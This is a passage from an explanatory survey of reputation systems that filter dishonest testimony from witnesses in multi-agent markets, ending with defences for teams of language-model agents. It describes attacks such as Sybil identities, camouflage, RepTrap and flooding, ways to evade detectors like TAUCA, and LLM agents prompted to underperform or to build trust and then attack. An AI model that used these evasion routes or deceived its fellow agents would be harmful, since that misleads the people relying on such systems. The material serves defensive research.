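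### Letting agents decide whether to advise

All these methods need agents that are willing to testify, but testifying takes resources and doesn't in itself benefit a self-interested agent. *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, by Jurca and Faltings, proposes paying agents for their testimony. In *A two-level solution to fight against dishonest opinions in recommendation-based trust systems*, Abdel Wahab, Bentahar and colleagues (2020) make advising voluntary and reward it with the right to ask for advice.

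A central recommender sends a request about B to every eligible agent. An agent with spare resources trains a decision tree, a simple machine-learning classifier, on its own past dealings and uses it to predict from B's characteristics whether B is trustworthy. The agent can check how accurate the tree is on its own data and stay silent if the accuracy is poor. The recommender then combines the answers, giving more weight to credible advisers. An adviser may never have dealt with B, in which case it is predicting B's trustworthiness from B's resemblance to other providers instead of reporting experience with B.

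To keep agents taking part, the scheme limits how many questions agent x may put to agent s, and raises the limit at regular intervals:

new limit = old limit + E + (E × x's credibility with s, rounded up) + 1

E is the number of s's requests that x has answered. If x has answered four and s believes x fully, x gains nine questions. If s does not believe x at all, x still gains five, so most of the reward is for answering. Abdel Wahab and colleagues expect agents that never help to lose the ability to ask, but the formula as printed gives even those agents one more question each time.

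Voluntary advice also changes who answers. Abdel Wahab and colleagues expect honest agents to withdraw when they are unsure, while dishonest ones have good reason to stay. In Sen and Sajja's population of 30 honest agents and 10 liars, the liars would make up 40% of the advisers if half of the honest agents withdrew, and 50% if two thirds did. A majority vote would then be of little use, so the recommender relies on the advisers' credibility rather than their number.

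Abdel Wahab and colleagues tested the scheme on ratings from Epinions, a consumer review site, and made 30% of the advisers attackers. They compared it with MET, an earlier method that searches for the best network of advisers by a process modelled on evolution:

| Attack | Average error, voluntary scheme | Average error, MET |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Camouflage: attackers are honest at first, then lie | 0.12 | 0.01 |
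| Whitewashing | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The voluntary scheme did better only against Sybil attacks, and MET's error there varied so much (±0.06) that the lead is uncertain. The error measure also divides by the number of advisers consulted, which favours a scheme that asks everyone. The voluntary scheme did far worse against camouflage attacks. Attackers who had earned high credibility began to lie in the fifth round, and the error jumped to 0.18 before the recommender started to lower their credibility. Abdel Wahab and colleagues did not test the scheme with compulsory advice, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from letting agents stay silent and how much from weighting the answers by credibility.

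## Filtering opinions by comparing them with one another

A newcomer to a market has no record of how accurate its witnesses have been, but it can still compare their reports with one another and set aside those that do not fit. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, classify such filters as endogenous, meaning that they use the statistics of the reports themselves to detect lies. Exogenous methods use what the agent knows about the witness, such as its past accuracy.

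### Testing each report against the pool

The best-known endogenous filter is the one that Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added to the beta reputation system in 2004. It gives each witness a beta curve based on that witness's counts alone, and checks whether the pooled score is a believable value on that curve. A first chooses a small share q, such as 1%, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It adds up the counts of all the witnesses still in the pool and computes their beta score, R.
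2. For each witness, it finds the point on the beta curve with a share q of the area to its left, and the point with a share q to its right.
3. It drops the witness if R lies outside those two points.
4. If any witness dropped out, it goes back to step 1 with the rest.

In the running example, the five witnesses report 25 good dealings and 25 bad ones, so R is 26/52, or 0.5. A then looks at how much of each curve lies on the far side of 0.5:

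| Witness | Good, bad | Area beyond 0.5 | Result with q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 8, 2 | 3.3% | stays |
| W2 | 9, 1 | 0.59% | drops out |
| W3 | 7, 3 | 11.3% | stays |
| W4 | 0, 10 | 0.05% | drops out |
| W5 | 1, 9 | 0.59% | drops out |

Together, W1 and W3 report 15 good dealings and 5 bad ones, which gives B a score of 16/22, or 0.73. A second round of filtering changes nothing. The filter has removed both liars, but it has also removed W2, because the lies pulled the pooled score too far from W2's honest report.

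Now suppose that W3 also lies and reports ten bad dealings. R falls to 19/52, or 0.37. The filter drops W1 and W2 because they are too far above R, and W3 and W4 because they are too far below it. Only W5 is left, so B scores 2/12, or 0.17. The score is wrong even though the filter dropped two of the three liars, because the third, W5, was close enough to R to be kept.

The result depends on q. With q at 0.5%, the first round removes only W4, so W2 and W5 remain. The pooled score rises to 0.62, which is too high for W5 to pass the second round. Removing W5 leaves the three honest witnesses and a score of 0.78. But if W3 is lying, the same setting keeps all three liars and gives B a score of 0.06. Sun and Liu, in *Security of Online Reputation Systems*, describe q as a sensitivity setting, where a smaller value produces fewer false accusations but misses more liars. A cannot tell from the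 reports alone which value to use.

A liar can also distort the result even if the filter removes its report. If W4 reports 100 bad dealings instead of ten, the pooled score falls to 0.18. The filter drops W4, but it drops W1, W2 and W3 in the same round, so W5 again decides the result. Zhang and colleagues list both this kind of flooding and a dishonest majority among the filter's weaknesses.

Many small false reports work just as well. A witness that reports a single bad dealing has such a wide curve that, with q at 1%, the filter removes it only if the pooled score is above 0.9. If thirty false identities that each report one bad dealing replace W4 and W5, the filter removes all three honest witnesses within two rounds, and B's score becomes 0.03.

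The quantile filter has done poorly against human attackers. Sun and Liu used data from a competition in which people with up to 50 false accounts tried to raise or lower the ratings of televisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 20 strongest attacks on a plain average shifted the score by a mean of 1.01 points, and the 20 strongest on the filter shifted it by 1.02. Over all the attacks, the filter reduced the mean shift only from 0.60 to 0.54. However, Zhang and colleagues found that when A had little experience of its own and most witnesses were honest, the filter beat a method that relies on A's own experience.

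If a system uses its ratings of providers to decide which witnesses are credible, a mistake about one provider can spread to others. In an attack called RepTrap, liars pick good items with few ratings and outvote the honest raters. The system then marks the honest raters as unreliable and the liars as reliable, which helps the liars attack their real target. Sun and Liu describe a simulated file-sharing network with 1,000 honest users and 50 false identities. In one comparison, RepTrap succeeded 60% of the time, while liars who built up credibility only through honest ratings succeeded 10% of the time.

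### Grouping similar reports

A can also group the reports and decide which group to believe. In Dellarocas's 2000 method, A splits the reports into a higher and a lower group and discards the higher one as ballot stuffing. This doesn't help against bad-mouthing. In the running example, A would discard the reports of all three honest witnesses, keep those of W4 and W5, and give B a score of 2/22, or 0.09.

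Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *An Integrated Clustering-Based Approach to Filtering Unfair Multi-Nominal Testimonies*, use A's own record to decide which group to believe. They also criticise an earlier filter by Weng, Miao and Goh that compares the entropy of A's record, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are, with the entropy of each report. Swapping the good and bad counts in a report leaves its entropy unchanged, so that filter cannot tell W2's nine good dealings and one bad from W5's one good and nine bad.

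In Liu and colleagues' method, iCLUB, A divides each witness's counts by their total and treats the result as a point. W1 becomes (0.8, 0.2), and A's own record becomes (1, 0). Starting from any point, A adds every point within a fixed distance to the group, then does the same from each new member until it finds no more. A believes only the witnesses in the same group as its own record. The method also works for ratings with more than two grades, since each extra grade adds a coordinate.

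In the running example, neighbouring honest reports are 0.14 apart, and the gap between W3 and W5 is 0.85. Any radius between these puts A in a group with W1, W2 and W3, whose reports give B a score of 0.78. If W3 lies, A still groups with W1 and W2, and B scores 0.82. Flooding does not help W4 either, because dividing by the total gives 100 bad dealings the same value as ten.

The division also discards the number of dealings, so A's two count as much as two hundred would. If a provider succeeds 80% of the time, there is a 32% chance that exactly one of two dealings fails. A's point would then be (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.28 from the nearest honest report, so with a radius of 0.2 A would believe nobody. There is also a 4% chance that both dealings fail, in which case A would believe W4 and W5.

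Liu and colleagues compare witnesses' reports about a provider B with an agent A's own record of B only when A has had enough dealings with B. Otherwise, A clusters reports in two rounds. It first clusters the reports about each of the other providers it has dealt with, and records which witnesses' reports match its own experience. It then clusters the reports about B and accepts those in the cluster that contains the most of these witnesses.

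The second round fails if most of the witnesses tell the truth about other providers and then lie about B. If three out of five do this, A believes them, because it has approved all five and the liars outnumber the honest witnesses. The method can also be slow. A simple version compares every pair of reports, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 witnesses, and A may have to repeat this for every provider it knows. iCLUB also does not separate liars from honest witnesses whose standards differ from A's, since both fall outside A's group.

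### Looking for sudden changes

Coordinated lies often arrive close together, so a shift in the ratings over time can expose lies that look plausible one by one. This is the idea behind TAUCA, a method that Liu and Sun (2010), in *Anomaly detection in feedback-based reputation systems through temporal and correlation analysis*, designed for rating platforms. It takes a provider's ratings in order of arrival and keeps a running total g, which starts at zero. After the kth rating, y_k, the total becomes

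g_k = max(g_(k−1) + y_k − μ₀ − ν/2, 0)

Here μ₀ is the average rating before the attack, and ν sets how large a change the method ignores. When g reaches a threshold h, the method raises an alarm. The formula detects inflated ratings, and it detects bad-mouthing if the signs of y_k and μ₀ are reversed.

Suppose honest customers always give B 4 out of 5, ν is 0.4 and h is 4.5. Each honest rating takes 0.2 off the total and each false 5 adds 0.8, so six false ratings in a row set off the alarm. If honest and false ratings alternate, the eighth false one sets it off. Because small excesses add up, attackers cannot avoid detection just by raising the average slowly, but they can if they keep the increase very small. If only one rating in five is false, the average rises by 0.2, which is ν/2, and the total keeps returning to zero.

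After an alarm, TAUCA estimates when the change began and ended and collects everyone who rated the provider in that interval. This group will include honest customers, so TAUCA then looks for groups whose rating behaviour is strongly correlated. In a second competition, people used fewer than 30 false accounts to lower one product's score. Sun and Liu report that with 20 false accounts, TAUCA found 92% of them with 4% false alarms, while the quantile filter found 67% with 57% false alarms.

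TAUCA assumes that a provider's quality is stable. If B gets worse, its honest customers will produce a run of low ratings that looks like an attack. The method also needs many ratings and the order in which they arrived. In the running example, A has only five pairs of totals, so it could not use TAUCA.

### Rejecting reports that contradict A's own view

If A already has an opinion of B, it can ignore reports that differ from that opinion by more than some distance d. Mundinger and Le Boudec (2007), in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, worked out how much lying this deviation test can withstand. The devices in their model pass on each other's messages but may refuse to in order to save battery power.

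In the model, B behaves well with probability θ. A keeps a good count α and a bad count β, with a forgetting factor close to 1. A share p of A's observations comes from its own dealings, and the rest, q = 1 − p, comes from a liar who always reports the worst possible behaviour. The worst report is 0, so it passes the test only when A's score, α/(α + β), is at most d. When it passes, A adds a weight ω to the bad count.

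If A rejects the lies, its score settles at the true value θ. If it accepts them, each observation adds on average pθ to the good count and p(1 − θ) + qω to the bad one, so the score moves towards pθ/(p + qω). But A goes on accepting lies only while its score is at most d. If the false resting point is above d, the score will rise past d on its way there, and A will start rejecting the lies. Lies therefore have no lasting effect as long as

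pθ / (p + qω) > d

With θ = 0.8, d = 0.5 and ω = 1, this holds until lies make up 37.5% of A's observations. If A gives second-hand reports half weight, the limit rises to about 55%. Beyond the limit, a truster that starts with a low opinion of B stays near the false value. One that starts with a high opinion may keep rejecting the lies, unless a run of bad luck in its own dealings with B lowers B's score below d.

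The calculation covers one honest device and one liar, though Mundinger and Le Boudec's simulations suggest that larger networks behave similarly. The liar is also crude. If it knew that A's score was 0.8, it could report 0.35, which would pass the test and lower the score, and then report an even lower value.

Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015), in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, object to rejecting reports for disagreeing. They prove that if witnesses do not collude, A can work out what each report implies on its own and then multiply the resulting curves. Surprising reports are more likely to be lies, but the multiplication already reduces their influence, so throwing them out as well is confirmation bias.

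In the running example, suppose A thinks each witness has an even chance of being truthful, and that a liar picks one of the eleven possible reports at random. Each report then multiplies A's curve by 1 + f(x), where f is the beta curve for that report. The 1 allows for the chance that the report is a lie, so no single witness can rule out any value of B's reliability. If A starts from its own two good dealings and multiplies in all five reports, B scores 0.79. If W3 lies too, B still scores 0.78. Without A's own two dealings, these scores would fall to 0.58 and 0.17.

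Muller and colleagues also simulated the harm that filtering can do. In their model, a provider's quality lies in one of ten bands, and each witness names the right band half the time. One truster rejected any report that seemed less than 5% likely to come from a truthful witness, given what it had accepted so far. Its conclusions depended on the order of the evidence. After reports of 0.04 and 0.07, it rejected a report of 0.72. But when it started with a direct interaction of quality 0.76 and a report of 0.43, it rejected the two low reports and accepted the report of 0.72.

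The first two witnesses named the same wrong band in one case in 36, and the truster then tended to reject later reports that named the right one. In a trading game, trusters that filtered reports earned less than those that kept every report, but much more than those that ignored witnesses.

The proof does not hold for witnesses that collude, because A can no longer treat their reports separately. But A's own dealings are independent of what the witnesses say, so Muller and colleagues consider it a fallacy to reject reports for contradicting those dealings, even under collusion. This objection applies to the deviation test and to iCLUB's use of A's record. Muller and colleagues accept that a filter can improve a cruder system, such as the beta reputation system, which simply pools the counts. A truster that can estimate how likely each witness is to be honest has less need of a filter.

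### What any rule can guarantee

All of these methods fail against some pattern of lies. In *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, Wang, Muller and Sun ask how well any rule can do against attackers who know the rule and can report anything. They assume that honest witnesses always report the right answer. A rule is ε-robust if it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the attackers report.

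Suppose A wants to judge B correctly both when W1 and W2 are the only honest witnesses and when W3 and W4 are. If the first pair recommends B and the second pair warns against it, A sees the same reports in both cases, so any rule will be wrong in one of them. This cannot happen if the two honest groups share a witness, because that witness gives only one answer. A rule can therefore judge B correctly in every case in a collection exactly when every two of the honest groups share at least one witness. The best rule does so for the collection of this kind with the highest total probability.

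When each witness's honesty is independent of the others', that rule is simple to find. A looks for the most probable group of honest witnesses that fits the reports, and believes what they say. If all the witnesses are equally likely to be honest, and more likely honest than not, this is the largest group that agrees, so the majority vote that Sen and Sajja used is optimal.

Majority rule loses this advantage when some witnesses are more likely to be honest than others. Suppose one witness is honest with probability 0.95 and two others are each honest with probability 0.7. A majority vote guarantees the right answer 89% of the time, but following the first witness alone guarantees it 95% of the time. Majority rule is also a poor choice when most witnesses are probably dishonest. If five witnesses are each honest with probability 0.4, a majority vote guarantees the right answer only 32% of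 the time, while following one witness picked in advance guarantees it 40% of the time.

Suppose that one party controls three of five witnesses, so those three are either all honest or all dishonest. That party is honest with a probability of 0.75, and so is each of the other two witnesses. A majority vote is safe only when the controlling party is honest, which is 75% of the time. If A counts the three as a single vote, the majority vote is safe 84% of the time.

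A could make that correction only because it knew who controlled whom. In general, it would need a probability for every possible group of honest witnesses, and there are 32 such groups for five witnesses and over a million for twenty. It would then have to find the most probable collection of groups in which every two groups share a member. Accepting one group rules out every group that shares no member with it, so A cannot judge the groups one at a time. Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard when collusion affects which witnesses A consults, so no known method can solve every large case efficiently. They give several shortcuts that find the best rule for some patterns of collusion, and show that a rule that sometimes chooses at random can beat any fixed rule.

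### Judging messages between language models

Agents that run on language models send each other sentences, so a filter can use the text of a message as well as any numbers in it. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that judges each message on six qualities: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity, and quality of writing. The method measures a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text, instead of asking the model to judge the message.

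A-Trust, a method by He and colleagues, uses a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. For every head, A-Trust measures how much attention the last piece of text gives to the message and averages this over the layers, which produces 32 numbers per message. They built a set of more than 20,000 messages, in which every bad message fails on exactly one of the six qualities, and trained a simple statistical classifier for each quality. The system blocks a message if any of the six scores exceeds its threshold. When the score for factual accuracy is unclear, a second model checks the message with a web search.

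He and colleagues tested the system on teams of four to six agents that answered questions in physics, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They used four kinds of attack that corrupt an agent or alter its messages:

| Method | Malicious messages caught | Messages blocked with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| A-Trust | 77–90% | 7–10% |
| Asking GPT-4o to rate the message | 50–68% | 4–10% |
| Measuring how improbable the text is | 43–65% | 2–6% |

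In one attack, an outsider intercepts and rewrites messages. A-Trust reduced this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5% on physics questions, with all the agents connected to each other. Another attack, which inserts errors into an agent's output, led the team to answer 74.5% of the questions wrongly in the same setting, and A-Trust reduced this to 49.1%. The team got about 40% wrong with no attack and no filter, so A-Trust removed most of the errors the attack had added. Without an attack, the filter raised the error rate by between 0.8 and 4.1 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the increase as less than 2%.

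The system also removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. In the tests, this removed every attacker and no honest agent. But these attackers misbehaved persistently. At the detection rates above, an agent that lied in only half its messages would have fewer than half of its messages flagged and would probably not be removed.

A-Trust would help little against W4. A message falsely saying that B failed in all ten dealings is still clear, relevant, consistent and well written, and a web search will not show that it is false because the dealings were private.

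## Weighing opinions by each witness's record

After A hires B and sees the result, it can check each witness's earlier report against that result. If five witnesses reported on B, a single job lets A check all five. By keeping a record of these checks, A can decide how much weight to give each witness's next report, even when it cannot tell from the report itself whether the witness is lying.

### Cutting the weight of witnesses that err

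Yu and Singh, whose referral search finds the witnesses, model three ways of lying about a true rating x between 0 and 1:

- A complementary liar reports 1 − x.
- A positive exaggerator reports α + x − αx, which moves the rating part of the way towards 1.
- A negative exaggerator reports x − αx/(1 − α).

The exaggeration coefficient α sets how far the witness departs from the truth. With α = 0.3, a true rating of 0.5 becomes 0.65 or 0.29. (The third formula makes sense only up to α = 0.5, because larger values produce negative ratings.)

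A gives every witness a weight of 1 to begin with. After each dealing, it updates the weight of everyone who reported on the provider:

new weight = old weight × (1 − (1 − b) × |report − outcome|)

The constant b, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient A is. With b = 0.5, a report that is off by 0.8 multiplies the witness's weight by 0.6, and three such errors cut it from 1 to 0.216. With b = 0, one completely wrong report reduces the weight to 0 permanently.

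A witness's weight determines how much A relies on its testimony. Yu and Singh's witnesses divide their belief into three parts: that B is trustworthy, that it is not, and undecided. If a witness with a weight of 0.216 reports 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, A multiplies the first two parts by the weight and adds the rest to "undecided", which gives 0.17, 0.02 and 0.81. A therefore treats a discredited witness as one that knows little, rather than treating its report as evidence for the opposite.

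In the simulation of 100 agents, the average weight given to complementary liars fell to about 0.2 in the first 5,000 cycles, while the weight given to honest witnesses hardly changed. The average error in the predicted ratings had fallen to 17% after 5,000 cycles and was below 5% after 8,000, or about 80 queries per agent.

The update never multiplies a weight by more than 1, so a witness that loses weight cannot regain it. Small errors also add up. An honest witness whose reports are off by 0.05 each time drops to a weight of 0.22 after 60 reports, about the same as the liar's after three.

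The other weakness appears if A scores each dealing as simply 1 or 0. Suppose A hires B ten times and B succeeds eight times. With b = 0.5, and with each witness's share of good dealings as its report, the weights end up as follows:

| Witness | Report | Weight after ten dealings |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.8 | 0.155 |
| W2 | 0.9 | 0.201 |
| W3 | 0.7 | 0.115 |
| W4 | 0.0 | 0.004 |
| W5 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

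The liars have almost no weight left, but W1, which rated B exactly right, has less weight than W2, which rated B too highly. A witness that had called B perfect would have kept the most weight, 0.25. A can avoid rewarding exaggeration by comparing reports with B's average over several dealings. Yu and Singh's agents grade each dealing on a scale from 0 to 1, which reduces the problem.

### Estimating how accurate a report is

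*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) records what happened after each kind of report from a witness, instead of keeping a single weight for that witness. The truster first decides whether it needs witnesses. It measures confidence in its own score as the share of its beta curve that lies within a chosen distance of that score. After A's two good dealings with B, only 34% of the curve lies within 0.1 of A's score of 0.75, so A would consult witnesses unless it required very little confidence.

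When a witness reports on B, A works out how likely the report is to be accurate:

1. It computes the report's beta score and finds which of five bands the score falls in: 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on.
2. It looks up its earlier dealings, with any provider, before which the same witness gave a report in the same band. It counts the successes, s, and the failures, f.
3. It draws the beta curve for these counts and measures how much of it lies inside the band. This share is the report's probability of accuracy:

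ρ = ∫ x^s (1 − x)^f dx over the band / ∫ x^s (1 − x)^f dx from 0 to 1

If A has no such record, the curve is flat and ρ is 0.2 for every report. Because the bands are separate, A can believe a witness's criticism but not its praise.

A then moves the report towards ignorance, which here means the flat curve, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. If E is the report's mean and σ its standard deviation, the adjusted values are

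Ē = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5)

σ̄ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289)

Finally, A finds the counts that would produce a beta curve with this mean and spread:

good = (Ē² − Ē³)/σ̄² − Ē − 1

bad = ((1 − Ē)² − (1 − Ē)³)/σ̄² − (1 − Ē) − 1

It adds these counts to its own. W1's report of eight good dealings and two bad has a score of 0.75, in the fourth band, and counts for more as W1's record grows:

| Earlier dealings after W1 gave a report in this band | ρ | Good dealings A adds | Bad dealings A adds |
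|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10, of which 7 succeeded | 0.54 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 20, of which 14 succeeded | 0.69 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

If A knows nothing about the five witnesses, their 50 reported dealings count as only about four, evenly split, and B scores 0.62. If A pools everything instead, B scores 0.52. Now suppose A can check each witness against ten earlier dealings. Seven of the ten went well for W1, nine for W2 and seven for W3. W4 and W5 had given reports in the lowest band, but seven of the ten dealings succeeded for each of them too. Their ρ is therefore about 0.0002, so A ignores them and B scores 0.75.

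Adjusting the spread as well as the mean protects A against flooding. If W4 has no record and reports 100 bad dealings instead of ten, A adds only about one bad dealing.

However, ρ measures only whether a witness's reports are right on average. In a market where seven dealings in ten go well, a witness that gives every provider 0.7 will eventually earn a ρ close to 1, although its reports don't help distinguish B from any other provider.

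Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS on 101 providers whose reliability ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each of the twenty witnesses was accurate, noisy or lying, and the liars reported the opposite of what they saw. For comparison, a truster that scores every provider 0.5 has an average error of 0.25. When some or all of the witnesses were liars, TRAVOS did at least as well as the beta reputation system with its quantile filter, and it improved with experience while the filter did not. The filter did slightly better when all the witnesses were noisy and A had fewer than ten dealings to check each witness against, probably because the noise averaged out.

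When all 20 witnesses lied, both methods did worse than a constant score of 0.5. TRAVOS was misled less, but it can at most ignore a liar. When ten witnesses lied and there were ten earlier dealings to check each witness against, consulting witnesses was for a time worse than relying on direct evidence alone. This did not happen with 20 earlier dealings.

### Borrowing other agents' view of a witness

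A new truster could use other agents' experience of a witness until it has enough of its own. Zhang and Cohen, in *A Personalized Approach to Address Unfair Ratings in Multiagent Reputation Systems*, propose a central server that stores every agent's ratings, each either good or bad. The truster computes two scores for a witness from these ratings.

The private score compares the witness's ratings with A's own. A pairs up ratings that the two gave to the same provider in the same short period, so that a change in the provider does not look like a lie. If F of the N pairs agree, the private score is (F + 1)/(N + 2). An honest witness whose tastes differ from A's also gets a low private score, which is useful because its advice would not suit A. The public score uses the same formula, but counts how many of the witness's ratings agreed with the majority of other agents at the time.

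A combines them according to how much private evidence it has:

credibility = w × private score + (1 − w) × public score

Here w is N divided by N_min, the number of pairs A needs before it relies on its own experience alone, and w stays at 1 once N passes that number. Zhang and Cohen take N_min from a standard statistical bound:

N_min = −ln((1 − γ)/2) / (2ε²)

where ε is the error A will accept in the private score and γ is how confident it wants to be. With γ = 0.8, A needs 115 pairs for an error of 0.1, but only 29 for an error of 0.2.

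The public score is dangerous when most witnesses lie. Zhang and Cohen work through a case in which A has 15 pairs with an honest witness, all in agreement, and 15 with a liar, all in disagreement. The majority of ratings in the system are false:

| Accepted error ε | w | Credibility of the honest witness | Credibility of the liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
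| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

They conclude that the method still works if A relies more on the private score. But to choose the right ε, A would have to know that the majority was lying, and the most cautious setting makes A believe the liar.

In a simulation with 80 witnesses, 48 of them dishonest, the combined score correctly fell as a witness lied more often, but the public score alone began to rise once more than 60% of the dishonest witnesses' ratings were unfair. The test favored the private score because A and each witness had each rated 80 of the 100 providers and so had about 64 in common, while a newcomer would have few or none.

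### Correcting a biased witness

A witness that always exaggerates by the same amount is as useful as an honest one, provided the truster knows the amount. *PRep* (Haghpanah and desJardins, 2012) therefore has the truster learn how each witness distorts its reports and undo the distortion. An optimistic witness reports each bad dealing as good with probability ω, and a pessimistic witness does the reverse. PRep considers 15 types of witness, of which one is honest and the others are optimistic or pessimistic with ω from 0.1 to 0.7.

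To learn a witness's type, A needs a provider that both have dealt with. Suppose that provider served A well in 10 dealings out of 20, and the witness claims 14 out of 20. An optimist with ω = 0.4 would turn about four of ten bad dealings into good ones, so that type fits best. PRep computes a probability for every type with Bayes' rule, allowing for A's uncertainty about the provider. When the witness later reports on a provider that A has never used, A corrects the number of good dealings:

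true good = (reported good − ω × total) / (1 − ω)

If the same witness reports 16 good dealings out of 20, A reads this as (16 − 8)/0.6, or about 13.

The correction becomes less reliable as the bias grows, because dividing by 1 − ω magnifies chance variation in how many dealings the witness altered. If 10 of 20 dealings were really good, the standard deviation of the corrected count is 2.6 dealings for ω = 0.4 and 4.8 for ω = 0.7. At ω = 1, the witness reports every dealing as good, so A learns nothing from the reports.

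Some biases do not show in a witness's reports. For example, an optimistic witness has nothing to alter in the record of a provider that never fails, so the witness looks honest. In one of Haghpanah and desJardins's tests, about 7% of witnesses were honest, but PRep classified about 28% as honest. More reports from the same witness about other providers would correct this error.

The tests used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with varying stakes, in which the provider's choice to cooperate or defect counts as a good or bad dealing. A truster that relied on direct evidence alone earned 1.89 points a round. When it also used reports from a possibly biased witness, corrected by PRep, it earned 2.17, almost as much as the 2.18 it earned with an honest witness. In a separate test with ten witnesses, PRep's average error in judging a provider's competence was 0.043 after ten direct dealings, compared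 with 0.078 for TRAVOS. By 30 direct dealings, their average errors were equal. The witnesses in these tests distorted their reports exactly as PRep assumes, which must account for some of its advantage.

The same reasoning applies to Yu and Singh's complementary liar, which alters good and bad dealings alike, though PRep does not cover it. If A knew that W4 and W5 always swapped their counts, it could swap them back. It would then have 45 good dealings and 7 bad, and B would score 0.85. This works only if the liars start from real experience. If W4 made up its ten failures without ever dealing with B, swapping them would give A ten imaginary successes.

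A liar can also exploit the correction. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, advise a truster to ignore sources that are right less than half the time rather than reverse their votes. A malicious source that knows A reverses its votes can mislead A by telling the truth. PRep similarly assumes that a witness does not know whether A has already dealt with a provider. A witness that knew could report honestly on the providers A had tried and lie about the rest.

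### How much errors in the weights matter

A never knows exactly how accurate its witnesses are. Bai and colleagues ask how much this costs in a weighted majority vote, where each witness backs one answer and the answer with the greatest total weight wins. If witness i is right with probability p_i, and the witnesses are independent, the best weight is

weight_i = ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

Two witnesses with p = 0.6 have a weight of 0.41 each, and a third with p = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, so the third outvotes the other two combined.

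In practice, A has to use estimates of these probabilities. Bai and colleagues assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that witnesses which A rates at 0.7 are right 70% of the time on average. They prove that A is then right exactly as often, on average, as it expects to be, however rough the individual estimates are. It could still do better if it knew the true probabilities. If a is the accuracy A expects and no estimate is off by more than δ_i, the loss is at most

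(1 − a) × (1 − Π (1 − δ_i / (2(1 − p_i))))

where the product runs over all the witnesses and p_i now stands for the estimates. Take four witnesses with estimates of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, each off by at most 0.05. A expects to be right 84.5% of the time, and the formula limits the loss to 5 percentage points. The actual loss is much smaller. Even if every estimate is off by the full 0.05, with over- and underestimates equally likely, the average loss works out at about 0.6 points. Small errors usually leave the ranking of the possible coalitions unchanged, so the same side wins the vote.

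In Bai and colleagues' numerical examples, overrating a witness tended to do more harm than underrating it, because an overrated witness can decide votes it should not. This supports starting with little trust in any witness, as TRAVOS does.

The assumption of unbiased estimates fails when a witness changes its behaviour, because its old record then makes it look more reliable than it is. Yu and Singh assume for simplicity that witnesses behave consistently, and TRAVOS assumes that no agent's behaviour changes. Under TRAVOS, a long honest record also protects a witness for some time after it starts to lie. Suppose a witness has given A ten reports in the top band, and nine of the dealings that followed went well. If it then praises a bad provider in the same way and the dealing fails, ρ drops below one half at once. If its record is five times as long, with 45 successes in 50 dealings, ρ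 drops below one half only after six such failures. A forgetting factor would shorten the delay but, as usual, reduce precision.

### Weighing language-model agents

Language-model agents can judge each other's work, so their ratings can serve as testimonies. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, have several agents solve the same task and mark each other's solutions. An agent's score is the weighted average of its marks, and the weight of each marker j depends on its reputation r_j, which lies between 0 and 1:

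weight_j = exp(r_j) / Σ exp(r_k)

If the score w reaches a threshold, the agent's reputation rises from r to r + 0.1 × w × (1 − r). Otherwise it falls to r − 0.1 × w × r. The system then picks agents for the next task, favouring those with high reputations but also trying agents it has rarely used.

The penalty formula contradicts the paper's explanation, which says that worse work leads to a larger drop. With r = 0.5 and both scores below the threshold, an agent loses 0.025 for a score of 0.5 but only 0.01 for a score of 0.2. The weights are also too similar to exclude anyone's opinion. Since exp(1) is about 2.7 times exp(0), a completely discredited agent still has more than a third of the influence of a fully trusted one. DRF also uses the same number to rate an agent's work and its marking, so it has no defence against a skilled agent that marks its rivals down.

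Lou and colleagues tested DRF with teams of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-R1. To create bad or malicious agents, they used a prompt that told some of them to answer at a low level of ability and get most answers wrong. For each programming task the system chose three agents, and for each logic puzzle five:

| System | Programming, 6 agents | Programming, 18 agents | Logic puzzles, 6 agents | Logic puzzles, 18 agents |
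|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 84.3% | 92.9% | 64.6% | 70.5% |
| DyLAN, in which agents also rate each other | 80.2% | 88.3% | 62.5% | 66.2% |
| Reflexion, in which agents criticise and revise answers | 74.2% | 86.5% | 53.1% | 60.3% |

DRF came first in all four settings, 2 to 5 percentage points ahead of DyLAN. But every agent was prompted to mark strictly, whatever its ability, so the test shows that DRF can find poor workers but doesn't show how it copes with dishonest markers.

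Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, deal with agents that deliberately build up a reputation and then attack. In their setting, ten agents answer the same question and the system combines the answers into one. If three trusted agents agree on a wrong answer and each has more than 2.3 times the weight of an honest agent, they outvote the other seven. MiniRep therefore checks each answer before it counts the votes:

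1. It estimates the answer's quality, q, from its agreement with the other answers and from the judgement of a small language model trained to recognise correct ones. A second, very small network looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees.
2. It multiplies the agent's weight from past tasks by exp(3 × (q − median quality) − 8 × risk), where the risk figure combines the warning signs in this answer with the agent's record of suspicious behaviour.
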